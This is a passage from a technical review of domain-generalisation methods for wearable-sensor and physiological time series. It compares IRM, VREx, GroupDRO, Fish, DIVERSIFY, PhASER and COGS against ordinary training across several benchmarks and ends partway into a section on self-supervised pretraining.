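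Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an older relative, asks whether the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. It multiplies the network's scores by a number w, which is fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of the risk with respect to w:

P = (1/m) Σ_d (∂R_d(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²

A larger w makes the predictions more confident. A classifier that relies on the misleading feature with 85% confidence is underconfident in the domain where that feature is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so the slope is nonzero in both. A classifier that relies on the stable feature with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both domains.

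IRM handles noisy domains better than VREx, but it does not help with pure covariate shift. If the new wearers only walk more slowly and every window keeps its correct label, a classifier that has learned the right probabilities already satisfies IRM's condition and instead needs more training examples of slow walking.

### Weighting the worst domain: GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) replaces the average risk with the risk in the worst source domain, max_d R_d(f). In practice, it gives each domain a weight q_d, trains on the weighted sum Σ q_d R_d(f), and updates the weights after every step:

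q_d ← q_d exp(η R_d) / Σ_j q_j exp(η R_j)

The step size η determines how quickly the weights change. Suppose three devices start with equal weights and have risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 0.1, the third device's weight rises from 33.3% to 34.7% in one step. If the risks stayed constant, it would reach 99.5% after 100 steps.

GroupDRO protects against any target that is a mixture of the sources, because the risk on a mixture can't exceed the risk on its worst component. It gives no guarantee for a sensor on the shin, which is not a mixture of sensors on the waist, thigh and arm, or for a baseline that has drifted beyond its range in training, which is not a mixture of earlier baselines.

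GroupDRO also shares VREx's difficulty with noisy domains. The Samsung watch has the lowest accuracy in HHAR, so GroupDRO would concentrate on its windows. It contributes only 370 of the 13,674 windows, and a network can easily memorise that few.

### Aligning the gradients: Fish and Fishr

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of the network's weights raises the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Fish favours weights for which the gradients of different domains agree. If G_i is the gradient of the risk in domain i, its penalty is the negative average of the inner products:

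P = −average over pairs i ≠ j of G_i · G_j

For example, a network might have one weight for step rhythm and one for the phone's orientation, with gradients of (−2, −3) in the first domain and (−2, 1) in the second. ERM steps against their average, (−2, −1), and so increases both weights. In the inner product of the two gradients, rhythm contributes 4 and orientation contributes −3, so the penalty discourages reliance on orientation.

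Calculating this penalty directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Fish approximates it by copying the network, training the copy on one domain after another, and then moving the original network's weights part of the way towards the copy's.

Fishr compares the spread of the gradients instead of their direction. For each domain, it calculates the gradient of the loss for every single window and takes the variance of each component, which gives a vector v_d. With v̄ as the average of these vectors, the penalty is

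P = (1/m) Σ_d ‖v_d − v̄‖²

Both methods assume that differences in the gradients reveal unreliable features. A harmless difference in scale can violate this assumption for Fishr. In the last layer, the gradient for one window is the prediction error multiplied by the feature. If one phone's readings make a feature 20% larger, the variance of that gradient component rises by 44%, even when the prediction errors are the same.

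### Averaging a penalty over time

An image has one label, whereas a long recording may have a label for every few seconds. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore adapted the penalties for WOODS. For a penalty that applies to each prediction, they use

P_d(f) = (1/n_d) Σ_i (1/|S_i|) Σ_{t in S_i} p(f, X_{i,1:t}, Y_{i,t})

where n_d is the number of recordings from domain d, S_i is the set of labelled moments in recording i that belong to that domain, and p is the penalty at one moment. The network sees only X_{i,1:t}, the readings up to time t.

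Suppose one recording has two labelled moments, each with a penalty of 3, and another has eight, each with a penalty of 1. The averages within the recordings are 3 and 1, so P_d is 2. Pooling all ten moments would give 1.4, because the recording with more labelled moments would count for more. VREx and IRM use the risk of a whole domain, so the researchers average the loss in the same way before calculating the variance for VREx or the slope for IRM.

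The main benefit of the adaptation is that one night's recording can contribute its early hours to one time-based domain and its late hours to another. The adaptation makes no difference in a dataset such as HHAR, where each five-second window has one label and belongs to one device.

### The 2022 results on real data

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues compared ERM with eight alternatives on five real datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method in three repeated searches, and chose among the settings by source validation, which measures accuracy on held-out data from the source domains. The table shows accuracy on unseen domains. LSA64 contains sign language videos, and the other datasets contain sensor signals.

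| Method | CAP (sleep, new machine) | SEDFx (sleep, new age group) | PCL (imagined movement, new research group) | HHAR (activity, new device) | LSA64 (video, new signers) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.8% | 67.3% | 64.3% | 84.4% | 53.4% | 66.4% |
| IB-ERM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 64.4% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 67.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 60.8% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 85.6% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
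| GroupDRO | 62.0% | 65.2% | 64.8% | 84.2% | 46.3% | 64.5% |
| IRM | 58.7% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 82.9% | 45.0% | 62.6% |
| VREx | 48.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 46.8% | 59.6% |

The best alternative, IB-ERM, beat ERM by 1.2 points, and about two thirds of that advantage came from the videos. On the four sensor datasets, IB-ERM and spectral decoupling each gained only about half a point. Their clearest success was on sleep recordings from a new age group, where each gained more than two points.

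IB-ERM penalises the variance of the features within each domain, and spectral decoupling penalises large scores. Neither method compares domains with each other, and both resemble ordinary regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. All the methods from the four families in the table did worse than ERM on average.

VREx lost 14 points on CAP and 11 on SEDFx. Unequal difficulty among the machines may explain part of the loss on CAP, but not all of it. Even a network trained on all five machines scored only 63.4% on machine C, compared with 77% to 79% on the others. The people recorded on machine C were also much older, with a mean age of 73. But when machine C was held out, the four remaining machines were about equally difficult, and VREx still scored 33.8% on machine C, compared with 40.1% for ERM.

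IRM and VREx did best on the benchmark's artificial tasks when the researchers chose models by their accuracy on the target. Those tasks contain the kind of misleading feature that the two methods address, but such features do not seem to be the main problem in the real recordings.

### HAROOD and the effect of the network

HAROOD, the activity-recognition benchmark by Lu and colleagues, is a broader test. It compares 16 methods on six datasets of daily activities, hand gestures and emotions. Its eleven tasks cover new people in all six datasets, new stretches of time in three, new body positions in one, and a new dataset in a test that combines four. Lu and colleagues ran each task with a convolutional network and with a Transformer, which relates all parts of a window to one another through learned weights. They trained 88,320 networks in total.

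No method won consistently. On DSADS, a dataset of daily and sports activities, CORAL was best for new people, while ordinary training (ERM) was best for new body positions. The overall ranking, which adds up each method's ranks on the separate tasks, also depended heavily on the network. ERM++ came first with the convolutional network and 14th with the Transformer. ANDMask and LAG rose from 14th and 12th with the convolutional network to the top three with the Transformer.

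ERM++, which led the convolutional ranking, is ordinary training with better technique. It trains only the final classifier at first, then fine-tunes the rest of the network, and it averages the network's weights over the course of training. It does not compare domains either.

A fall from first to 14th place may reflect only a small change in performance, because ten of the 16 methods had F1 scores within two points of one another on DSADS.

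The DSADS scores are also the best evidence for the specialised objectives. CORAL scored 84.3%, GroupDRO 83.5% and ERM 80.1%, and 13 of the 15 alternatives beat ERM. But ERM's settings may have lowered its score. Lu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 for ERM, whereas Napoli and Borin, who used the same optimiser on phone data, tried none above 0.001.

Results differ again on the activity dataset PAMAP2. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025) found that ERM beat CORAL and GroupDRO there. The paper also reports that its own method, built for activity signals, gained about 8.5 points over ERM on new body positions. Gains that a paper reports for its own method need an independent test. In HAROOD, two earlier methods for activity recognition, LAG and DDLearn, ranked only 12th and 15th with the convolutional network, far below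 what their original papers had suggested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their own changes to the code may be partly responsible.

### New stretches of time

For the time scenario, Lu and colleagues held out each quarter of the recordings in turn. They repeated the test on EMG recordings of gestures, using windows of 100, 200 and 500 readings (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds).

| Method | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
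|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| CORAL | 77.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| VREx | 62.7% | 65.2% | 76.1% |
| GroupDRO | 76.8% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Fish | 77.7% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Fishr | 77.4% | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| ERM++ | 64.7% | 69.4% | 73.3% |

Fish and Fishr beat ERM by two to six points at every window length, the most consistent gain among the four families. But this result comes from one dataset, and a gain within a session may not carry over to another day. VREx's accuracy rose by 13 points between the shortest and longest windows, which makes it risky for a designer who can't test it on the target domain.

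Lu and colleagues write that ERM++ dominates the time scenario with a convolutional network. On this dataset it scored below ERM at all three window lengths, so its lead presumably comes from the other two datasets.

### 410,400 training runs on phone data

In 2026, Napoli and Borin tested 13 objectives, including ERM, on unseen datasets and unseen body positions. They used four networks and combined each objective with five ways of initialising the network and four variants of its architecture. With all the settings, held-out domains and repetitions, this came to 410,400 training runs.

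Changing only the training objective from ERM to another achieved very little. On unseen datasets, no objective was significantly better than ERM when results were averaged over the networks, and several were significantly worse. ERM++ did best, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. On unseen positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM. Four networks and four positions give only 16 averages to compare, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of a point or two.

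Those results use the settings that performed best in source validation. Napoli and Borin also counted how often each objective beat ERM across all the settings they tried, which indicates the risk of choosing a poor setting.

| Objective | New dataset: runs better than ERM | Mean difference in points | New position: runs better than ERM | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 32.9% | −2.0 | 52.1% | 0.0 |
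| VREx | 21.2% | −7.0 | 52.1% | −1.0 |
| GroupDRO | 31.4% | −1.6 | 52.7% | +0.4 |
| Fish | 35.1% | −1.8 | 62.2% | +1.4 |
| Fishr | 30.6% | −2.3 | 54.0% | +0.3 |
| ERM++ | 47.9% | −0.8 | 60.4% | +1.1 |

VREx's average is low partly because its settings included penalty weights of up to 100,000. Fish again looks like the best of the four families, at least on new positions.

Label shift can't explain these disappointing results, because each domain was the target in turn and every target domain had equal numbers of windows from each activity.

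### Convolution kernels that depend on the input

The clearest single improvement came from changing the network. In an ordinary convolutional layer, the short filters, or kernels, are the same for every window. Dynamic domain generalisation (DDG) assembles a new kernel for each window x from several learned templates T_k:

K(x) = Σ_k α_k(x) T_k

A small extra part of the network calculates the weights α_k(x) from the window. One template might respond to a bounce on the y axis and another to a bounce on the x axis. Turning the phone sideways in the pocket could then shift their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. Training does not force the templates into these roles. The templates and the rule for combining them stay fixed after training, so DDG needs no target data and is not a form of test-time adaptation.

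With ERM, DDG significantly raised average accuracy on unseen datasets, by 1.4 points. Almost all of the gain came from one of the four networks, a Transformer that improved by 5.7 points. The other three changed by +0.8, +0.5 and −1.2 points. The Transformer also had the lowest accuracy with plain ERM, 63.0%, so DDG may mainly have compensated for a weak network.

Two other modifications, MixStyle and EFD-Mix, lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.9 and 3.4 points respectively. MixStyle exchanges the means and standard deviations of features between examples, on the assumption that they represent style. In a motion signal, these statistics may also help distinguish walking from running.

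Combinations did better than single changes. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% on unseen datasets, 2.9 points more than plain ERM. On unseen positions, the same combination gained 4.0 points. Adding self-supervised initialisation, in which the network first learns from unlabelled recordings, raised the gain to 4.9 points, for an accuracy of 52.5%.

Some methods helped only in combination. In a small convolutional network tested on unseen positions, ERM++ alone lowered the score by 0.5 points and DDG alone lowered it by 0.2, but together they raised it by 5.3. Across networks and combinations, the largest improvements were in distinguishing between stairs, walking and running.

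These gains are probably somewhat too high. Napoli and Borin chose the settings within each combination by source validation, but they ranked the 260 combinations, including plain ERM, by accuracy on the target, so the best result will be partly due to luck. Only 49 combinations beat plain ERM on unseen datasets, but 229 did on unseen positions, which is harder to explain by separate luck in each combination. However, all of them are compared with the same ERM baseline, and if that baseline scored low by chance, nearly every combination would appear to help.

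Results also depend heavily on the network, which the averages obscure. On unseen datasets, ERM++ with DDG gained 9.5 points in the Transformer, 2.5 in a second network and 1.1 in a third, so the fourth, a residual network, must have lost more than a point. The residual network scored 70.8% with plain ERM, slightly above the 70.5% that the best combination averaged over all four networks. With plain ERM, the best and worst networks were almost eight points apart. A designer may therefore gain more by comparing networks than by comparing objectives, provided that source validation identifies the better network.

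### Why the gains are small

A penalty can only detect features whose behaviour differs between the source domains, and there are few source domains. PCL, for example, has three domains, so only two remain for training when one is held out. Suppose a network could use 80 misleading features, and each source domain after the first revealed half of those still undetected. With four source domains, ten misleading features would still look reliable.

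Even a visible difference is hard to measure from little data. The methods usually calculate their penalties from small batches, and Napoli and Borin's batches contained 24 windows from each source dataset. In the VREx example, with error rates of 10% and 20%, random variation in batches of 24 adds about 0.0026 on average to the variance of the two error rates, slightly more than the 0.0025 that comes from the real difference. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove this noise, because a variance is never negative.

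The stable feature, with an error rate of 25% in both domains, is even noisier and gets an average penalty of 0.0039, although its true penalty is zero. The misleading feature's penalty is 0.0051, which halves the difference between them, so VREx switches to the stable feature at λ = 83 instead of 40. Neighbouring windows from the same person are also very similar, so the real noise is larger than this calculation assumes.

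CORAL has a similar problem, because the covariance matrix of 128 features has 8,256 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 24 windows. Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to 31 outputs, whose covariance matrix has 496 distinct entries, and used batches of 128 images.

The benefit of these objectives also depends on the type of shift. In the image experiments by Ye and colleagues, VREx scored 56.3% and ERM 29.9% on coloured digits, where the misleading feature is simple and its reliability varies between the sources. On two more realistic datasets with misleading correlations, their scores differed by less than one percentage point. A new phone position changes the waveforms as well as the correlations, and equalising the risk on waist and thigh recordings does not teach a network the waveforms that walking produces at the shin.

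Finally, some shifts change the correct label for a window, as when the flat, motionless phone moves from a trouser pocket to a waist bag. If the sources include both placements, the penalties can discourage the network from using orientation, even though orientation would have helped it classify correctly for a new user who carries the phone in a trouser pocket. If all the sources come from trouser pockets, orientation looks reliable in every domain, so none of the penalties discourages its use.

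## Do methods built for nonstationary signals do better?

Nearly all of these penalties require a domain label for each window, and sensor recordings often lack such labels. Several newer methods are built for signals, and some need no domain labels. These methods usually beat ordinary training (ERM) by about four points or more in the papers that introduced them, but other teams often find much smaller gains.

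### Normalising each window by its own statistics

The simplest of these methods, instance normalisation, applies the usual formula with each window's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, channel by channel:

x′ = (x − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Forecasting models such as *AWEMixer* (2025) use this step to remove differences in level and scale between series.

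A sensor with gain α and offset b turns x into αx + b. The window's mean becomes αμ + b and its standard deviation becomes ασ, so normalising the window cancels both errors if ε is negligible. The table shows this for an invented walk with two bounces per second, with acceleration in m/s².

| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Height of the bounce after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, bounce of 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
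| Same walk, gain 10% too high, offset 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.41 |
| Run at the same step rate, bounce of 12 | 0 | 8.49 | 1.41 |
| Motionless wearer, sensor noise only | 0 | 0.03 | No bounce, but noise 33 times larger |

All three rows become identical, although only the first two were meant to. A network may still recognise running, which usually has quicker steps and a different waveform shape, but it can no longer use the most obvious clue, intensity. For accelerometers, the loss outweighs the benefit, because their gain errors are often around 1%, whereas the run in this example is four times as intense as the walk.

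A larger ε is a useful compromise. With ε = 0.5, the two walks have heights of 1.14 and 1.16, the run has a height of 1.34, and the noise stays at 0.06. This removes most of the gain error while keeping the signal from a motionless wearer small. Another option is to give the network σ as an extra input.

Normalisation can also distort windows whose statistics change partway through. If the wearer stands still for the first half of a window and walks for the second, σ is 1.5 and the bounce has a normalised amplitude of 2.0, compared with 1.41 when the wearer walks throughout. Standing still first makes the same walking look 41% stronger.

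Forecasting models usually use reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), whose last step returns the forecast to the original scale (*Noise or Signal?*, 2025). A classifier outputs a label, so it has no such step and cannot restore the intensity that normalisation discarded. Even in forecasting, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues found several of RevIN's components redundant or even harmful when they removed them one at a time (*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, 2026). When Mohapatra and colleagues added RevIN to their activity classifier, average accuracy on new people was 88%, compared with 89% without it.

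### DIVERSIFY: searching for hidden domains

A dataset without domain labels may still contain several domains, such as brisk and slow walkers. DIVERSIFY, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, introduced, looks for the division of the windows that makes the hidden domains as different as possible. It then learns features that do not reveal this division. The designer supplies labelled windows and chooses the number of hidden domains, K. Training repeats three steps:

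1. The network learns to predict the activity and the hidden domain together. With six activities and K = 3 there are 18 combined classes, so walking in one hidden domain counts as a different class from walking in another. In the first round, all windows belong to the same domain.
2. The program calculates a centre for each hidden domain in the space of features and assigns every window to the nearest centre. It then recalculates the centres and reassigns the windows. During this step, training discourages features that reveal the activity, because otherwise the "domains" might simply be walking, sitting and lying.
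3. The final layers learn to predict the activity from features that do not reveal the domain assigned in step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 use gradient reversal to keep unwanted information out of the features. An auxiliary classifier is trained to predict this information from the features, while the layers that produce the features are trained to increase its error. After training, only the activity classifier from step 3 is used. DIVERSIFY needs no domain labels or target data.

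The theoretical argument for the method is an upper limit on the error in the target domain Q:

error on Q ≤ λ + Σ φ_i error_i + ½ min_S d(S, Q) + ½ max_{i,j} d(P_i, P_j)

The P_i are the hidden domains, the φ_i are weights that sum to one, and d is a distance between distributions. S can be any distribution whose distance from the weighted mixture of hidden domains is at most the largest distance between two hidden domains. Step 2 pushes the hidden domains apart, which allows more choices of S and may include one closer to the target. Step 3 makes the domains more alike, which lowers the last term.

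The argument has two weaknesses. First, making the domains more alike shrinks the range of S again, so the formula does not show that the method can provide both benefits at once. Second, the paper treats λ, the error of the best single classifier for the source and target domains together, as small, but it is large under concept shift, as with the flat phone in a trouser pocket or a waist bag.

The original results were nevertheless strong. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains.

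| What is new in testing | ERM | Best other method | DIVERSIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (muscle signals from gestures) | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| People (average of three activity datasets) | 75.7% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Body position | 30.6% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| Dataset | 33.3% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| People, after training on one person | 50.2% | 55.9% | 61.7% |

The largest gain was on new datasets, where many things change at once. However, the researchers tried values of K from 2 to 10 and recorded the best performance on the unseen domain. A designer without target data cannot choose K this way, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

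The method can fail when a hidden domain coincides with an activity. If volunteers lie down only at the end of each session, after the strap has slipped, removing the effect of the slipped strap from the features may also remove the information needed to recognise lying down. Using more hidden domains did not always help.

It is also unclear what the hidden domains represent. DIVERSIFY split one volunteer's walking into more than one domain. The split could reflect speed, turns in a corridor or a moving sensor, and the researchers leave the meaning of such splits to future work. In an extended version titled *DIVERSIFY*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used the learned features to detect activities absent from training, such as a fall.

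### PhASER: separating magnitude and phase

A Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of oscillations, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle at a given moment). PhASER, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, builds on the idea that phase carries information about how a signal's statistics change.

It first doubles the training data by adding a Hilbert-transformed copy of every window. The transform delays each oscillation by a quarter of its cycle (90 degrees) without changing its magnitude. A pure bounce at 2 cycles per second then looks as if the window had started an eighth of a second earlier.

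A real step contains several frequencies, and the transformation changes its shape. For example, the signal 3 cos θ + cos 2θ, where θ completes one turn per step, has sharp peaks of 4 and shallow troughs of about −2.1. The transformed copy, 3 sin θ + sin 2θ, has peaks of 3.5 and troughs of −3.5 but keeps the original label.

PhASER then calculates a short-time Fourier transform, which analyses successive short stretches of the window to show how its frequencies change over time. This produces a map of magnitudes and a map of phases. A separate encoder, a small network, turns each map into features. PhASER normalises the features in separate frequency bands, merges the two sets and averages over frequency, which leaves a sequence in time.

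Finally, a residual connection carries the phase features past the intermediate layers and adds them to the output:

r = F(merged features) + g(phase features)

Here F processes the sequence over time, and g converts the phase features to a matching format. Mohapatra and colleagues added this shortcut because information about nonstationarity fades as the other layers merge and average the features.

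The WISDM experiment that compared magnitude with phase also supports the separate encoders.

| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Magnitude only | 81% |
| Phase only | 62% |
| Both, joined into one input | 73% |
| Both, with separate encoders | 85% |

Adding phase to the same input as magnitude lowered accuracy by eight points. One likely reason is that phase depends on where the window starts. Starting the window an eighth of a second later shifts the phase of a 2 Hz bounce by 90 degrees, even though the person's walk is the same. The separate encoders scored four points higher than magnitude alone, but the scores in the first three rows varied by about three points between runs, so the advantage is less certain than it looks.

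PhASER's reported relative gains in accuracy over the best competing method are 5% on average and up to 13%. The largest gain is on HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, where PhASER reached 87% accuracy on new people, compared with 77% for the best competing method. The gains were 6 percentage points on UCI-HAR, 3 on WISDM, 2 on sleep stages and 1 on hand gestures. When the researchers trained on one person from HHAR and tested on the other eight, PhASER reached 64%, compared with 53% for DIVERSIFY.

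On WISDM, the complete PhASER network reached 86% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81% without the Hilbert copies and to 82% without the residual connection. A version that used only magnitude, with a residual connection for the magnitude features, reached 83%. Phase therefore helps, but much of PhASER's accuracy on this dataset does not depend on it.

Mohapatra and colleagues' comparison with ERM is less convincing, because their version of ERM was probably weak. It scored only 47% on HHAR and 70% on UCI-HAR, whereas Lu and colleagues found generally high accuracy on UCI-HAR in HAROOD, the activity-recognition benchmark, with little difference between methods. The gains over DIVERSIFY and the other strong competitors are a better guide.

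The Hilbert transform also removes a signal's constant part. If the readings still contain gravity, the copies of "standing" and "lying" windows lose the direction of gravity but keep their different labels. The transform also changes the waveform's shape, which Mohapatra and colleagues themselves warn about for physiological signals. In their gesture results, removing the copies lowered accuracy from 69% to 61%, which suggests that the change in shape does little harm there.

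Frequency-based inputs also helped in *GenHAR* (2026), an activity recogniser for last-mile delivery, where they reduced the differences between domains. Its network weights parts of the signal according to the physics of motion sensors, which improved generalisation too.

### Augmentation from sensor physics

When a designer can describe how the sensor might change, the program can create suitable training windows directly. For a three-axis sensor, it replaces each reading x with

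x′ = α Q x + b

where Q is a random rotation, α a random gain and b a random offset. Suppose a phone reads (0, 9.81, 0) while its wearer stands still. A 30-degree rotation turns this into (4.9, 8.5, 0), a gain of 1.02 into (5.0, 8.7, 0), and an offset of 0.3 on the first axis into (5.3, 8.7, 0). The label is still "standing". The gyroscope's readings need the same rotation, because it turns with the phone, but a separate gain and offset.

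The program imitates a different sampling rate by interpolating the readings at new times. If the rate fluctuates, the program can perturb the individual time stamps, as *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (2024) describes.

The random changes need sensible limits. A phone in a loose pocket can face almost any direction, but a device on the forearm mostly turns around the arm. Oishi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ohashi and colleagues that allowed only such turns for a wrist device. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than with unrestricted rotations, but the study tested only three classes of action. Adding random noise, another common augmentation, can imitate a noisier sensor but not a quieter one or a constant offset.

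Oishi and colleagues' simulation of the wearer's joints can also replace some data collection, for example by combining one volunteer's movements with another's sensor placement. When the researchers applied several such changes together, they needed up to 60% fewer training volunteers to match ordinary augmentation. However, the method requires filming the volunteers or fitting them with motion-capture equipment.

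Rotation needs far fewer resources but has a narrower use. *Data Augmentation of Time-Series Data in Human Movement Biomechanics* (2025) points out that it adds no data from new participants.

### COGS: selecting causal features

Causal methods try to separate variables that determine the label from those that only correlate with it. *COGS* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this without domain labels by alternating between two stages.

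In the first stage, an encoder converts the window into several hidden variables that change over time, and a decoder reconstructs the window from them. Each hidden variable i has a learned probability p_i of being a cause of the label. The program uses these probabilities to switch variables on or off at random, and only those that are on reach the classifier. Training minimises

Σ_d R_d + β Var(R_d) + λ Σ_i p_i

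together with the reconstruction error and a term that keeps the hidden variables consistent with the assumed causal process. The middle term is the VREx penalty on unequal risks R_d. The last term puts a price on every variable, so training keeps only those that improve the predictions enough.

The second stage calculates domain features from the variables that are switched off, since these should capture what is peculiar to the person or device. It then clusters the windows by these features, and the clusters become the domains for the next round of the first stage. After training, COGS needs only the encoder, the selected variables and the classifier.

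The theory behind COGS rests on strong assumptions. A reversible function must map the hidden variables to the readings, so there cannot be more hidden variables than channels. A three-axis accelerometer could reveal at most three, which is few for a signal affected by gait, the phone's orientation and a loose strap. The theory also assumes many sufficiently different domains, but most sensor datasets have only a handful.

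The causal direction is also doubtful, because COGS defines a causal variable as one that influences the label, whereas in activity recognition the activity produces the signal. It is safer to say only that the selected variables' relation to the label looks stable. Phone orientation would also look stably related to the label if every phone in the training data was in a trouser pocket.

COGS had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets that Song and colleagues tested. It beat ERM by 5 to 12 points and the next-best method by 0.6 to 4.1. They also measured how accuracy changed as they added COGS's components on three of the datasets: USC-HAD and PAMAP2, which contain physical activities, and WESAD, which contains physiological signals for recognising emotions.

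| Version | PAMAP2 | USC-HAD | WESAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.6% | 65.9% | 47.4% |
| Hidden variables, all of them used | 53.8% | 66.7% | 50.4% |
| Only the selected "causal" variables | 55.9% | 67.4% | 52.0% |
| Inferred domains added (complete COGS) | 60.1% | 71.2% | 58.1% |

In COGS, selecting the causal variables added only 0.7 to 2.1 points, while replacing the predefined domains with inferred ones added 3.8 to 6.1. More of its gain therefore seems to come from searching for hidden domains, which DIVERSIFY also does, than from causal selection.

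### What happens when other teams run the methods

COGS and PhASER both compared their methods with DIVERSIFY, so three teams have measured its gain over ERM. The table shows the datasets with scores from both the original paper and a later one.

| Dataset | Original: ERM → DIVERSIFY | Rerun: ERM → DIVERSIFY | Team of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS (activities) | 80.3% → 88.2% | 78.1% → 81.1% | Song and colleagues |
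| USC-HAD (activities) | 69.7% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 69.0% | Song and colleagues |
| PAMAP2 (activities) | 77.1% → 80.8% | 48.6% → 50.9% | Song and colleagues |
| EMG (gestures) | 67.4% → 77.1% | 54% → 75% | Mohapatra and colleagues |

Song and colleagues found that DIVERSIFY gained 2 to 3 points over ERM, where the original paper had found 4 to 8. Mohapatra and colleagues found twice the original gain on gestures, but only because their ERM scored 13 points lower than in the original paper, while DIVERSIFY scored slightly lower. A gain over ERM therefore means little unless the ERM score is also competitive.

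Papers can even disagree on whether a method beats ERM. AdaRNN, an earlier method that divides a series into periods and matches their distributions, scored seven points below ERM on PAMAP2 in the original DIVERSIFY paper but eight points above it in Song and colleagues' experiments. ERM's own score differed by 28 points between the two papers, so the teams must have prepared the data or trained the networks very differently.

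These reruns come from teams promoting their own methods, who have little reason to spend time tuning a competitor's. Benchmarks treat all methods the same, but neither HAROOD nor Napoli and Borin's study of phone data includes DIVERSIFY, PhASER or COGS. They do include several older methods built for activity recognition.

HAROOD tested two methods built for nonstationary signals, LAG and DDLearn. LAG aligns features across domains, using both parts of the window and the whole window. DDLearn uses altered copies of the data to learn more varied features. With the convolutional network, LAG ranked 12th of 16 and DDLearn 15th, both below ERM. With the Transformer, LAG ranked 3rd and DDLearn 15th.

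Lu and colleagues suspect that the changes they made to fit the methods into a common codebase affected the results, and they invite the original authors to contribute their own versions. However, Wang Lu and Jindong Wang, two of HAROOD's three authors, also co-wrote LAG and DDLearn. HAROOD is therefore not an independent rerun, but the overlap also makes a simple misunderstanding of the methods less likely.

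The detailed scores suggest that results depend heavily on the setup. On new people in DSADS, LAG had the second-highest F1 score, 84.0%, compared with 80.1% for ERM. On gestures, DDLearn scored 45% with a small network but 70% with a large one, where it was two points behind ERM. Its low rank may therefore be partly due to a network that was too small.

In a more independent test, Napoli and Borin ran LAG and three other methods, DIFEX, FIXED and SDMix, on phone recordings from unseen datasets and unseen body positions. DIFEX transfers knowledge about phase between networks, while FIXED and SDMix create new training examples by blending existing ones. The table covers all the settings they tried.

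| Method | Runs better than ERM | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| LAG | 38.8% | −1.4 |
| DIFEX | 34.7% | −1.7 |
| FIXED | 44.2% | −1.4 |
| SDMix | 46.9% | −0.8 |

These averages include poor settings, but none of the four had a significant advantage when settings were chosen by source validation either. FIXED with DDG's input-dependent kernels was one of the best combinations for unseen datasets, with an accuracy of 69.4%. ERM with the same kernels scored 69.1%, so FIXED added only 0.3 percentage points.

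Like PhASER, DIFEX relies on phase. Song and colleagues found that DIFEX beat ERM on all four of their datasets, by 0.2 to 5.5 points, so its failure on phone data doesn't rule out an advantage on other data.

Networks designed for sleep recordings had similar difficulties. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* tested two of them on six datasets not used in training. LG-SleepNet averaged 73.5% and SleepEEGNet 63.7%, while the paper's ordinary baseline averaged 78.8%. A general method that matches feature distributions reached 79.3%.

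For sensors that measure continuous quantities, *Ordinal Aligned Domain Generalization for Sensor-Based Time Series Regression* (Shi, Li and Zomaya, 2025) reports a prediction error 13% lower on average than 14 competing methods, but this result also comes from the researchers who developed the method.

Most tests of these methods also use new people, positions or datasets, even when the stated problem is change over time. Of the ten earlier activity recognition methods that HAROOD lists, only one had been tested on new time periods. In HAROOD's own time test on gestures, LAG stayed within 0.6 points of ERM at every window length, and DDLearn was more than 20 points below ERM. The results for DIVERSIFY and PhASER come from new people, positions and datasets, so they do not show whether either method would keep working after a sensor ages or someone re-attaches the electrodes.

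## Does pretraining on large sensor collections close the gap?

DIVERSIFY, PhASER and similar methods still learn from a handful of labelled domains. Pretraining adds recordings that need no labels. A network first learns general features from them, and a classifier then learns the activities from a smaller labelled set. Pretraining accounts for much of the accuracy of image classifiers, although some of the benefit came from pretraining data that resembled the test images. In activity recognition, the gains have mostly been a few points, and the best pretrained network in BenchHAR, the 14-dataset benchmark, scored only 61% F1 on unseen datasets.

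### Two ways to learn without labels

Pretraining of this kind is self-supervised, which means that the program makes up both the questions and the answers from the recordings. LIMU-BERT, for example, hides parts of a window and trains a network to fill them in. The usual loss for such masked reconstruction is the mean squared error over the set M of hidden readings:

L = (1/|M|) Σ (x_{c,t} − x̂_{c,t})²

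Here x_{c,t} is the true reading on channel c at time t and x̂_{c,t} is the network's prediction. Suppose the program hides half a second of a walk with two bounces per second, each 3 m/s² high. Filling the gap with zeros gives an error of 4.5 on that channel. A network that has learned the rhythm can continue it through the gap and bring the error close to zero, so it learns about step rate and intensity without the label "walking". But reproducing the effects of a swinging watch strap or a badly calibrated axis also lowers the loss, so the network's features may describe the device as well as the person.

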